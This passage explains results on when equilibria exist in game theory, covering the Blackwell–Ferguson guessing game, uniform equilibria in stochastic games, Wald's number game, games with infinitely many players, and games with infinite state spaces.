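Player 1's long-run average is therefore at most δ. Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can do much better by remembering player 2's picks. Player 1 chooses a whole number $N$ and lets $m$ be $N$ plus the number of 0s player 2 has picked so far, minus the number of 1s. Player 1 then guesses 1 with probability $1/(m+1)^2$, so the chance of a final guess rises with each 1 that player 2 picks.

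To see why this works, let $w(m)=\frac{m}{2(m+1)}$, and count a correct final guess as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Whatever player 2 picks, the expected value of $w$ after the day equals its value before. With $m=1$, $w$ is 1/4 and player 1 guesses 1 with probability 1/4. The expected value is $\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac34\cdot w(0)=\tfrac14$ if player 2 picks 1, and $\tfrac14\cdot0+\tfrac34\cdot w(2)=\tfrac14$ if player 2 picks 0. If player 1 never guesses 1, then $m$ has stayed positive, so player 2's 1s never outnumber the 0s by $N$ and player 1 averages at least 1/2 in the long run. Since $w$ is below 1/2, player 1 is guaranteed at least the starting value $w(N)=\frac{N}{2(N+1)}$, which is 0.45 for $N=9$ and 0.495 for $N=99$. No policy guarantees 1/2.

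Existence results for long-run play therefore concern approximate equilibria and allow policies to depend on the history. The usual target is a uniform equilibrium payoff, which is a list of payoffs, one per player, such that for every ε some single policy is an ε-approximate equilibrium with nearly those payoffs in all sufficiently long finite versions of the game. According to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026), Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has one, whether or not it is zero-sum. Solan had proved the same in 1999 for three-player absorbing games, in which play can leave only one state.

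Whether it holds for every finite game with three or more players is still open. Neyman called this a foundational open problem in a November 2026 paper. According to Solan's *Uniform Equilibrium*, it holds in several special classes, including irreducible games, in which play keeps returning to every state whatever the players do. Irreducible games even have stationary equilibria.

For correlated equilibrium, *Correlated Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Solan and Vieille, 2002) proves that every finite game, with any number of players, has a uniform equilibrium payoff if a device sends each player a private signal at every step. The device may base its signals on earlier signals but does not need to observe the states or actions. Much less is known about devices that send signals only once, before play. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular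 Absorption Structure* (2025) reports that Solan and Vohra proved existence for these devices in absorbing games, and that the proof has not yet been extended to all stochastic games.

Shared randomness can also come from the game itself. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) studies games in which each player chooses when to stop and payoffs depend on who stops first and when. It proves that approximate Nash equilibria exist for any number of players if what the players jointly observe over time always contains enough fresh randomness, such as an endless series of coin tosses. The players use these observations in place of a public signal. The result holds without this condition for three players, but it is unknown whether the condition can be dropped for four or more.

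### Infinitely many actions or players

Even a one-step game may have no equilibrium if its action sets are infinite. In a game Wald described in 1945, two players each name a whole number, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. However player 2 randomises, for any $\delta > 0$ there is a number that player 2 exceeds with probability less than $\delta$. Player 1 can name the next number and win with probability at least $1-\delta$, and player 2 can do the same. Each player can therefore get a payoff arbitrarily close to 1 by deviating, so an ε-approximate equilibrium must give each player at least $1-\varepsilon$. The two payoffs sum to zero, so ε must be at least 1. The argument uses only each player's own distribution of numbers, so it also rules out approximate correlated and coarse correlated equilibria with $\varepsilon < 1$.

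Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a one-step game with finitely many players has a Nash equilibrium if the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. The theorem doesn't cover games in which players can choose any whole number, because the set of whole numbers is not compact. Continuity matters too. In 1957, Sion and Wolfe found a zero-sum game in which both players choose a number between 0 and 1, the payoffs are discontinuous, and even approximate equilibria don't exist.

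*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) restores existence by letting players randomize with finitely additive probabilities, which must add up over finitely many disjoint sets but need not over infinitely many. Such a probability can give every single whole number probability zero and still give the whole set probability one, so that the number drawn exceeds any given number with probability one. Every game with bounded payoffs then has a Nash equilibrium, with any number of players and any action sets.

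The drawback is that the strategies may no longer determine the payoffs. In Wald's game, every payoff from a sure win for player 1 to a sure win for player 2 is an equilibrium payoff. Only three of these payoffs are limits of finite versions of the game. The limit is a tie if both players can name equally large numbers, and otherwise a win for the player who can name larger ones.

With infinitely many players, Nash equilibrium can fail to exist even when everyone has two actions. Suppose each of countably many players chooses In or Out. Out gives a payoff of 0, while In gives 1 if finitely many players choose In and −1 if infinitely many do. If the players randomise independently, the probability that infinitely many choose In is either 0 or 1, by Kolmogorov's zero-one law. If it is 0, everyone prefers In, so infinitely many choose In, and if it is 1, everyone prefers Out, so no one chooses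 In. Both cases are contradictory, so no Nash equilibrium exists.

A correlated equilibrium does exist. A mediator tosses a hidden fair coin. On heads, the mediator tells each player $i$ to go In with probability $1/i$, independently of the others. Since $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ is infinite, infinitely many players are told In with probability 1. On tails, the mediator draws a random whole number $K$ with $P(K \ge i) = 1/i$ for every $i$, and tells players 1 to $K$ to go In. Each player is equally likely to be told In on heads and on tails, so players learn nothing about the coin from their recommendations. In and Out both have an expected payoff of 0, so nobody gains by disobeying.

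### Infinitely many states

Infinite action sets can also prevent an equilibrium from existing when play has more than one step, because a player who reacts to earlier actions faces infinitely many situations. Harris, Reny and Robson (1995), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*, gave an example with two stages, compact action sets and continuous payoffs. Players move simultaneously within a stage and see all earlier moves. The game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning no strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium after every history.

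Tiny differences between actions can serve as a shared signal. Suppose player 1 first names a number between −1 and 1 and prefers to stay close to 0, and two other players later coordinate on B if the number was positive and on S if it was negative. If player 1 can name only multiples of 0.001, choosing 0.001 or −0.001 at random gives the other players a public coin toss and keeps player 1 close to 0. As the grid gets finer, both choices approach 0, and in the limit the other players no longer get a signal. Harris, Reny and Robson proved that an equilibrium exists for a large class of such games if the players observe a public random signal before each stage.

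Fink and Takahashi's argument fails in a similar way for infinite state sets. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) explains that the usual proof for general state sets relies on finding a fixed point among the payoffs from Nash equilibria of the stage games. In each state, the set of these payoffs is not convex in general, so the fixed-point theorem does not apply. A public signal makes the set convex by letting players randomize jointly between equilibria, and the proof then yields a stationary correlated equilibrium.

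Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, showed that there is a gap between the two notions. Levy gave two discounted games with finitely many players and actions and a continuum of states. The first has deterministic transitions and only one player moving at a time, and it has no stationary equilibrium, not even an approximate one. The second was meant to have no stationary Nash equilibrium under a stricter condition, common in economics, that every transition probability has a density with respect to one fixed distribution over states. A stationary correlated equilibrium always exists under this condition. McLennan found an error in the second example, and Levy and McLennan's corrigendum (2015) replaced it with a correct one by Levy.

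Requiring an equilibrium only from a given starting distribution, rather than from every state, would not restore existence. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) shows that, in discounted games of the kind it studies, a stationary Nash equilibrium from a given starting distribution can be turned into one that works from every state. If such a game has no stationary Nash equilibrium that works from every state, it therefore has none from a given starting distribution either.

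The 2013 paper proves that a stationary Nash equilibrium does exist if, roughly, part of the next state is random in a way that the current state and actions cannot influence. Players can use that part to choose between equilibria, so they need no outside signal.
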